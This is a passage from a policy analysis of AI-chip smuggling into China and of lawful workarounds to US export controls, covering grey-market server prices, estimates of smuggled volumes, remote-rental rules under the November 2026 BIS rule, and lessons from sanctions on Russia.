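| 2024 | One H100, in orders of 2,000 or more | $48,000–52,000 | $25,000–37,500 | 1.3–2.1 | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | 3–3.5 million yuan | About a third less | 1.5 | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | Server with eight B300s | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters |
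| April 2026 | The same | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | The same | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | Financial Times |
| 10 October 2026 | The same | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | $550,000 | 4.4 | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | The same | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–7 | Washington Post |
| Early December 2026 | The same | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | South China Morning Post |

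The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives the Reuters figures for the B300, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the Financial Times figure for June. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's visit to Shenzhen, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) repeats the South China Morning Post's findings.

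The ratio roughly halved between the last two rows, although the price in Shenzhen barely moved. The Washington Post used an estimate of the US price by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, while the South China Morning Post used third-party listings. Nvidia doesn't publish a price, and US prices vary with the server maker and configuration. The ratio for June would be 2.0 instead of 2.8 if it were calculated with the US price of $550,000 that Reuters had reported two months earlier. The rise in the yuan price is therefore better evidence than any single ratio.

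The Chinese prices are mostly quotes, and many quotes lead to no sale. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes a middleman, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300 servers and two months later had not completed a deal. One evening he waited outside a hotel where a server owner was supposed to be staying, and the forty or fifty people he found there were all middlemen too. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the trade, and many offers were for servers that did not exist.

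Rents are another reason to doubt the highest quotes. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Reuters. At that rate a buyer who paid 22 million yuan would need almost ten years to earn the money back. Either rents have risen several-fold since then, or few servers sell at the quoted price. One reseller said rents had risen nearly 10% since mid-November.

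If the quotes are roughly right, the incentive to smuggle has grown greatly. Suppose M is 10% of the US price and L equals the US price. At late-2025 prices, smuggling a B300 server was profitable only if the chance of capture was below about 2%. That threshold rose to about 25% by April 2026, and at $3 million a server it is about 67%. Bringing it back down to 16% would require an L of about $12 million per server. M has probably risen too, since smugglers need new routes when officials close old ones, so the recent thresholds are too high by an unknown amount.

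### What the premium shows

A higher price in China can mean that fewer chips are arriving or that more buyers want them. Suppose dealers sell 1,000 servers a month and the price doubles. If they now sell 500, enforcement has probably reduced supply. If they sell 1,500, smuggling has grown. Nobody publishes the number of servers sold, so the price alone can't show which has happened.

Reuters' sources gave several reasons for the rise in early 2026. The crackdown after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March had reduced supply, and nobody knew when H200s would arrive legally. Chinese AI companies also needed far more computing power. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide had risen from 5% to 32% in a year. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that suits AI start-ups because it has 96 gigabytes of memory,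 also rose, from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 by June, according to Thubron. The card is much easier to hide than a server, so the crackdown presumably restricted its supply less, which suggests that demand accounted for a good part of the rise.

Most of the increase in the Chinese price came before the November 2026 rule. The price rose from about 8 million yuan in June to over 17 million on 10 October, five weeks before BIS released the rule. The rule can explain at most the rise since then, to 22 million. It may have increased demand for smuggled chips, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips abroad have to find them at home.

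Prices fell outside China as they rose inside it. The average hourly rent for a B300 in the United States dropped from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker noted an unusually large number of used B300 systems for sale since the rule, as operators in South-east Asia tried to reduce their exposure. If those sales lower what smugglers pay in a hub, the rule will have widened the price gap by both raising prices in China and lowering them elsewhere. That would give smugglers a stronger incentive just as BIS asks sellers to check their customers more carefully.

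A falling premium is just as hard to interpret, and a small one may mean that enforcement is weak. In late 2025, B300 servers cost only about 14% more in China than in the United States. Smugglers could hardly have accepted that margin if they expected to lose many shipments, unless they were buying below the usual US price. This fits the prosecutors' account of the Super Micro scheme.

The premium in Shenzhen would also fall, even if customs officers seized no more servers, if buyers had better alternatives. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to weaken when the US government said in July 2025 that it would allow sales of the H20 again, according to Epoch AI. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. Donald Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones are out, according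 to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). That gives buyers who believe him a reason to wait.

Chinese chips don't yet seem able to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. The premium on smuggled chips also suggests that Chinese chips fall short, despite Nvidia's claims about Huawei's progress, because companies with a good substitute would not pay several times the US price.

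Dealers don't necessarily gain from tighter controls. A Shenzhen dealer who gave his surname as Wu told the Washington Post that new restrictions raise prices, but that "after a certain point" demand becomes very low, which is bad for business. This account comes from a Russian summary, The Insider's *WP*, which adds that the server he was selling had cost $2 million two months earlier.

### Nvidia's argument that smuggling does not pay

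Nvidia says smuggling is a bad deal for the buyer. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a copy of the Financial Times story, reports that in July 2025 the company called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition". In April 2026 it told Reuters that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure", because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems.

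AI servers run hot and fail often, so a buyer who can't get support or replacement parts from Nvidia should pay less for one. This lowers R but hasn't stopped the trade, and R has stayed above the US price in every year for which there are figures. Some lenders also think the equipment will hold its value. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Shanghai bank lent 96 million yuan against hardware that included the 72-chip rack whose serial number led to Gigabyte. Jensen Huang had claimed that these systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

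The argument is stronger at December 2026 prices than when Nvidia first made it. By Freedom Bunker's calculation, $3 million would rent the same eight chips in the United States for about 52,000 hours, or six years of continuous use, which is probably longer than a chip's useful life. A Chinese company that could rent at that price would be foolish to buy. But the November rule has made such rentals much harder to get, so the smuggled server may still be its best option.

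### Counting the chips

No one has counted smuggled chips directly. Researchers and journalists have estimated their number from sellers' listings, known cases, planned data centres, customs data and company records, each of which is incomplete in a different way.

#### Sellers and contracts

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces in 2024 and found 132 listings for restricted chips inside China. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Caijing's account of Shenzhen supports that caution, because forty middlemen can advertise the same server, or one that none of them has.

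Grunewald and Fist therefore base their main estimate on a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and send on part of what they receive. Grunewald and Fist based the number of fronts and the size of the orders on press reports where they could, and ran the simulation with many combinations of values. The median result for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

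The Financial Times estimated, from contracts and people who knew about the deals, that distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months before July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s. Contracts are better evidence than listings, but the total covers only the sellers the reporters found.

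#### Planned data centres, trade gaps and purchase records

In 2025 Bloomberg studied tender documents and similar records for dozens of planned data centres in western China, which together would house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Tenders list what operators hope to buy, and some of these operators may never have obtained the chips. In October 2026, however, Bloomberg's sources said US officials now believed at least 115,000 chips had been smuggled into China, according to Engadget. The officials have not published their evidence.

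Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on smugglers' accounts. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order. Importing the servers is legal in China, so the buyer has little reason to hide them there, while the exporter has a strong reason to hide them in Malaysia. Some of the gap may instead come from goods that only passed through a Malaysian port or from servers without restricted chips. The gap may not include chips that enter China through Hong Kong.

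C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips it could identify in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, in about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its figures "almost certainly understate" the total. Exports of AI chips to Vietnam have needed a licence since 2023, so the shipments through Vietnam suggest that smugglers also use countries in the stricter tier.

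#### Company records

The Information reported in November 2026 that companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive had helped move at least 240,000 chips worth about $7.5 billion to China since 2023. It based this on company registrations and accounts from people who knew the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*. Megaspeed bought $4.6 billion of the total, a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix bought $2 billion, and a Shanghai data-centre operator bought most of the rest.

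These figures record purchases, and some of the chips apparently never left Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had imported. If that count was right and the chips are still there, at most about 154,000 of the 240,000 could have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The sources also disagree about the mix of chip models. The Information describes mostly H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI thinks the missing Megaspeed chips were mainly B200s, which have more than twice the computing power.

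#### Epoch AI's combined estimate

Epoch AI's estimate of the total is the most detailed, and it is based on two separate calculations. One starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then reduces the figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China, and divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has been discovered.

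The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators discovered. A rough calculation counts three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases, then deducts 20% for inaccurate reports, leaving about 153,000 H100-equivalents. The total is about 610,000 if investigators discovered a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they discovered 10%, and 190,000 if they discovered 80%. Epoch AI's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

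The evidence for a detection rate of about 25% comes from tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch AI cites rates of 25% and 33%. Chip smuggling might be easier to detect, because the goods have serial numbers and few companies make them, or harder, because much of it happens outside the United States. Epoch AI argues that one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That is a good reason to choose a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't show how much higher.

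The other calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two calculations gives a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

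Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the same period. The three modelled estimates agree reasonably well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS result for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

### One scale

The table converts each figure to H100-equivalents and divides it by each of two estimates of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The smaller estimate, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, follows from Epoch AI's figures for legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. The larger, 2.8 million (with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

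| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power in China | Share including rented chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, contracts | Three months of 2025 | 44,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Malaysian trade gap | 2024–2025 | About 90,000 at H100 prices | 5% | 3% |
| CNAS, simulation | 2024 | 103,000 | 5% | 4% |
| Bloomberg, planned data centres | Plans reported in 2025 | 115,000 if all H100s or H200s | 6% | 4% |
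| The Information, company records | Since 2023 | 240,000 if all H100s or H200s | 13% | 9% |
| ChinaTalk, projection from CNAS | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 24% | 16% |
| Epoch AI, combined model | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 35% | 24% |

The smaller estimates each cover one trade route, one network or a few months, so they don't contradict the larger ones. They can't be added together, because a server that Megaspeed imported could be counted in the trade gap, in The Information's total and in a Shenzhen dealer's stock. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips converts to 103,000 H100-equivalents because it includes many older A100s. Much of the difference between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's arises because Epoch AI assumes more B200s and B300s in 2025.

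The Information's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the other estimates. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved about 466,000 chips, with at most 50,000 from Megaspeed. If even 150,000 came through this one network, either Epoch AI's total is too low and there has been more smuggling than the table shows, or the total is about right and investigators have now discovered a much larger share of the trade than Epoch AI assumed.

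CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40%) and 6% of its capacity for running models (1 to 30%). The second share is probably smaller because H20s, which are suited to running models, were legal then. Smuggling would have mattered more in 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 for several months and China then discouraged its own companies from buying it.

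Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would bring the Chinese share to about 8%. Some of those chips may have left China. One Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years.

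## Lawful ways round the categories

While smugglers were sending servers to Shenzhen, Chinese companies could use the same AI chips by renting them in Malaysia, and BIS did nothing to stop this. Chinese companies could also buy slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the American limits. Buyers with these lawful options have less reason to pay smugglers, but may turn to smuggling if the options disappear.

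Each route relies on something a category does not cover. Renting avoids rules about where chips go, redesign avoids limits on performance, and splitting avoids limits on quantity.

### Renting chips abroad

A data centre in Johor can lawfully import a server and then rent remote access to a customer in Beijing. BIS's old advice on computing services, as quoted by WilmerHale, left such rentals outside the regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

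By 2026 Chinese technology companies were among the biggest customers of data centres in South-east Asia. They rent abroad mainly to train models, which Chinese chips still do poorly, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. Tencent got access to B200s in December 2025 through a data centre near Osaka, and Oracle runs several data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 rose 176% from a year earlier, partly because it was prepaying for computing power.

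Renters could also change countries easily. After the White House said that Moonshot AI had used Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand, the company discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. When Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half in 2026 to curb smuggling, some Chinese groups responded by leasing.

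### Was renting ever lawful?

Most of the industry read "for an entity" in the October 2023 headquarters test as covering only chips sold to a restricted company. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to those sales. According to BIS, a seller also needed a licence if the restricted company paid for the chips indirectly, or if it was the data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power.

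BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, since "for" is broader than "to". If a Chinese company pays for a server in Malaysia and is its only user, the server was arguably bought for that company, whoever owns it on paper. The old advice on computing services doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it concerned data centres renting out computing power, while the 2023 control concerned sellers shipping hardware. A supplier could need a licence to deliver a chip that the data centre could then rent out without one.

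The main objection rests on fair notice, the principle that an agency cannot punish conduct its rules did not clearly forbid. National Law Review (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly define "for an entity" to include selling computing power as a service, and treats BIS's position as a retroactive ban. The 2023 text did not contain a 50% threshold either.

BIS's actions in the meantime also support the objectors. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about foreign data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. The warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and a supplier could need a licence if it knew that such a use was highly probable, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). If supplying a data centre used mainly by a Chinese company already required a licence, it would have been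 much simpler for BIS to say so then. This isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes warn about one offence without mentioning another. But when BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it described the change as "further aligning" remote access with the controls on physical shipments, which sounds more like an extension of the controls than a reminder of what they already covered.

BIS says companies that broke the 2023 control should report themselves. A company that does so accepts BIS's interpretation, while one that keeps quiet risks a heavier penalty if the interpretation stands. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises clients to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

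The other objection is that BIS may lack the power to control rentals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and a rental is not obviously any of these. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer within the country. A Malaysian operator that replaces a local tenant with a large Chinese one has therefore made a transfer, even though nobody has moved or sold the chips. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule can cover chips installed before it existed.

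WilmerHale doubts that the statute clearly reaches this far. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. The bill had some bipartisan support but has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Agencies also ask for laws to confirm powers they believe they already have, so BIS's support is weaker evidence than it looks.

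The rule leaves a large gap however it is read. National Law Review notes that the new control does not cover renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under the control, while a supplier would need one to provide chips to a German data centre that rented the same company 758 H100s. Few American providers may want such a customer, given what happened to Oracle.

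### Oracle's lease to Tencent

On 4 November 2026, twelve days before BIS released the rule, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Oracle had cancelled a lease with Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent*.

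The lease would have given Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips for five years, in several Oracle data centres in South-east Asia. The Financial Times put its value at $7 billion, of which Tencent was to pay about 30% at the start. The full price works out at $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly a third less than the $2.35 that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August for an H100 on a one-year contract. The comparison is rough because nobody has reported which chips the lease covered. If they were all H100s, Tencent would have had about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the limit that BIS introduced two weeks later.

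According to The Insider, such leases broke no rule in force at the time, but BIS's later interpretation makes that less certain. The legality of Tencent's lease would depend on whether the company was going to use more than half of any one site, and on whether a first payment of about $2.1 billion made it an indirect buyer of the servers. Neither company has published the contract.

Tencent was under pressure at home too. Senior officials from Guangdong, where it is based, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, but the Financial Times attributes the cancellation to the American side. ByteDance and Alibaba still had large contracts with American providers at the time, so officials had not stopped the trade. An informal objection can end a lawful deal faster than a rule can, but it doesn't show other companies which deals are acceptable.

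### Nvidia's 51% condition

A day earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China. The condition covers only future contracts, according to five people cited in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but said US policy encouraged cloud companies to build on American chips and win business everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says the condition applies worldwide and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed it on, apparently without putting it in any official document.

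The figure is close to the 50% line that BIS published two weeks later, but BIS asks whether a single restricted company is the main user of a data centre, while Nvidia adds all Chinese customers together. Two unrelated Chinese firms that each rent 40% of a site would pass BIS's test but fail Nvidia's.

For any large operator, Nvidia's condition is much looser than the new limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese firms and satisfy Nvidia, but since 19 November it has needed a licence to rent those firms more than 757. Some operators found even Nvidia's condition hard to meet. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

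### Chips made to fit the limits

A chip fell outside the October 2022 rule if its link to other chips was slow enough. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400. Slower links make it harder to train a model across many chips, but programmers can compensate by reducing the traffic between them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours.

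Any licence threshold encourages companies to design products just under it. Suppose the limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a company has a chip with 5,000. The chip earns almost nothing in China, because officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial. If the company slows it by 5%, it can sell as many as Chinese buyers want. According to Capacity's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, a later chip of this kind, in the quarter of 2025 in which the US government began to require a licence for them, all before the requirement took effect.

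The performance-density limit of October 2023 was meant to fix a weakness in limiting TPP alone. A designer could split an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far above the 5.92 limit. To get below 5.92 at that TPP, each chip would need about 670 square millimetres of silicon instead of 204. The buyer could still assemble the same computing power, but only with more than three times as much silicon.

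The density limit doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, so a designer could split the H100 into ten smaller chips and sell them all. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to do the work of one H100.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The grey zone, where a seller had to notify BIS first, started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, and at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. The H20 was about 1% below the first threshold and about 9% below the second. Fortune (2025) describes it as a chip designed to comply with US rules.

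The 2023 limits still achieved much more than those of 2022. The H800, designed to meet the 2022 limits, had all of the H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20, designed to meet the 2023 limits, had 15% of it. A chip just under a limit is a sign of failure only if officials set the limit in the wrong place. Their mistake with the H20 was to ignore memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100, and reads from it faster, so it is good at running trained models. The licence requirement of April 2025 therefore covered the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds.

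BIS seems to have learned from this. In January 2026 it set a condition that H200-class chips must already have been on sale in the United States, which stops companies from designing new ones to fit just below the limits.

Chinese demand has spread to smaller cards. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and have ordered more than 6 million of the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export limits. Nvidia can reportedly make about 3 million of those in 2027. Compliant cards mostly suit simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model writes its answer.

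### Splitting orders and sites

The rules that BIS enforced before 2026 did not limit quantity, so buyers gained nothing by splitting their orders. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its small-order limit of 1,699 H100s a year, would have changed that if BIS had enforced it. A group that wanted 5,000 might have ordered them through three companies, and sellers would have had to trace the companies' owners to notice.

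The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP creates the same incentive for data centre operators. An operator could rent a Chinese firm 700 H100s at each of three sites, about 11 million TPP per site and 33 million in all. BIS addresses this with its clause on linked data centres, which adds up the TPP of sites that share workloads or copy data between them.

The clause should work well against training. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a firm that spread the job over three sites would have to link them. A finished model can run on unlinked sites, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. A Chinese firm could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run the same chatbot on all 7,570, without any operator exceeding the limit. If the firm's own software sent each user to the least busy site, BIS might say that the sites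 were balancing workloads and therefore linked, though the operators might not know about it.

A seller has the same difficulty, because asking an operator who its customers are won't reveal what those customers rent elsewhere. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that intermediaries can hide who finally receives the computing power. BIS can still write to individual companies to tell them they need a licence for particular customers or destinations, which lets it act on a split that the general limit misses.

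Splitting the tenant into several companies is less promising. The limit counts all restricted companies at a site together, so a firm gains nothing by renting through subsidiaries. Data centres must also check who controls their customers as well as who owns them. BIS says in the preamble that the control check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

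### Five hard cases

The table shows the legal position in each case before and after the November rule took effect. "Licence" means that someone in the supply chain needs one.

| Case | Before 19 November 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm buys AI chips | Licence since November 2023, though the rules were unclear from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence, which officials will normally refuse |
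| A non-Chinese firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one | Generally lawful, except for weapons or military-intelligence uses | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| A Chinese tenant uses 49% of a site | Lawful | Licence if its share exceeds 12 million TPP |
| A Chinese tenant rents 757 H100s, just under 12 million TPP | Lawful, but BIS disagrees if that is over half the site | No licence, unless it is over half the site |
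| A Chinese online shop rents chips for its recommender system | Lawful, but BIS disagrees if it uses over half the site | Exempt if the supplier reports it, though BIS's own text conflicts |

Buying through a Singapore subsidiary has the weakest claim to have been lawful. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) and the lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) accept BIS's view that its May 2026 guidance only clarified the headquarters test. Even so, some sellers apparently took the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule as permission. In a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), one unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese subsidiaries that year. Nvidia said it could not have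 shipped them, because the Commerce Department had separately imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. If so, the chips came from other sellers or the estimate is much too high. A seller without such a letter would have a better fair-notice defence than Nvidia.

Before November, a firm that trained a model for a Chinese client faced mostly indirect risk. BIS had warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support Chinese weapons or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no rule. BIS now counts the training firm's computing power as if the client were using it. The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, also covers customers that provide AI models to a restricted company. Read literally, this could include a German developer that trains a model for general sale and has one subscriber in Shanghai.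 It is unclear how much of the developer's rented computing power would count towards the limit.

The tenant with 49% of a site stays below BIS's old line and meets Nvidia's condition if the site has no other Chinese customers. Whether it needs a licence now depends on the size of the site. At 1,000 H100s, its share is 7.8 million TPP and no licence is needed. The limit is about 1,545 H100s, a small data centre by current standards. Before November, the tenant's main legal risk was that, under the other half of BIS's reading, paying for the servers in advance could make it an indirect purchaser whatever share it used.

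The limit applies to the speed of the chips and not to how long a tenant keeps them. At the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, a tenant with 757 H100s could repeat the final training run of V3 in about five months. But the 50% test has no minimum size, so the same tenant could exceed 50% at a site with 1,500 chips and fall below it at one with 1,600. On BIS's reading, even a supplier to a Chinese start-up that was the only user of a 100-chip data centre would have needed a licence.

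BIS wrote an exemption for recommender systems. The supplier's report must cover the customer, the computing power and the checks the supplier carried out. However, Katten points out that BIS's preamble contradicts the exemption by saying that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. The exemption also applies only to the new control, so an online shop that rents most of a data centre may still fall under BIS's reading of the old one.

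## What happened under sanctions and quotas on other goods

Governments sorted goods and buyers into categories long before BIS wrote rules for AI chips, so researchers have had more time to study the effects of those earlier rules. Since 2022 Western governments have banned sales of sensitive electronics to Russia and tried to limit its oil revenue. In the 1990s an international treaty ended production of ozone-depleting refrigerants in rich countries but let poorer countries continue. During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept common lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

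### Electronics for Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and several partners barred exports of goods that the Russian arms industry needs. Their common high-priority list covers 50 types of goods in six tiers, described in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a publication of the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute. Tier 1 is integrated circuits, which Russia has little ability to make itself. Lower tiers include wireless equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The controls cover all six tiers, so the ranking is mainly a guide to which goods exporters and customs officers should watch most closely.

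#### How much still arrives

Estimates of Russia's imports differ widely because researchers use different records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used Russian customs data on individual shipments. For the 45 product codes then on the list, imports averaged $1.04 billion a month before the controls, $565 million a month from March to July 2022, and $1.04 billion a month again for the rest of that year.

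The study reports that imports averaged $932 million a month from January to October 2023, 10% below the pre-war level. But its total for those ten months is $8.77 billion, or $877 million a month, which is 16% below the pre-war level. The $932 million figure matches the average since August 2022. The pre-war baseline is also inflated by the last quarter of 2021, when Russia bought $1.59 billion worth a month, apparently because it expected controls. Without that quarter, the baseline is about $890 million, and imports in 2023 had almost fully recovered. *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, likewise puts imports for all of 2023 at $12.5 billion, essentially the pre-invasion level.

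Statistics from the countries that sell to Russia show a much larger fall. The next edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), finds that imports fell by more than half in value for an extended period. These statistics miss whatever exporters conceal, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level data. The real fall is therefore probably smaller, but nobody can say by how much because complete Russian records end in 2023.

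Wartime demand would have changed Russia's imports even without sanctions, so *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compares sanctioned goods with similar goods that were not sanctioned. Imports of sanctioned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to the comparison group, while imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150%. The net fall was 27% through 2023, so new supply routes replaced about half of the lost imports. This is the best estimate of the bans' own effect, although it covers all sanctioned products and not just those on the high-priority list.

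#### New routes

Tier 1 chips used to reach Russia mostly through the Netherlands. Hong Kong is now the largest source, though its shipments are smaller than the Dutch ones were. Mainland China's share of all Russia's high-priority imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Bloomberg, using a different count, found that China supplies 90% of Russia's sanctioned technology imports (Moscow Times, 2026).

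In the first ten months of 2023, companies headquartered in the sanctioning countries still made at least 43.9% of the high-priority goods that Russia imported, but only 4.8% came directly from those countries. China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates shipped 86.2%. Western chipmakers often manufacture in Asia, so their products may never enter a country that enforces the sanctions.

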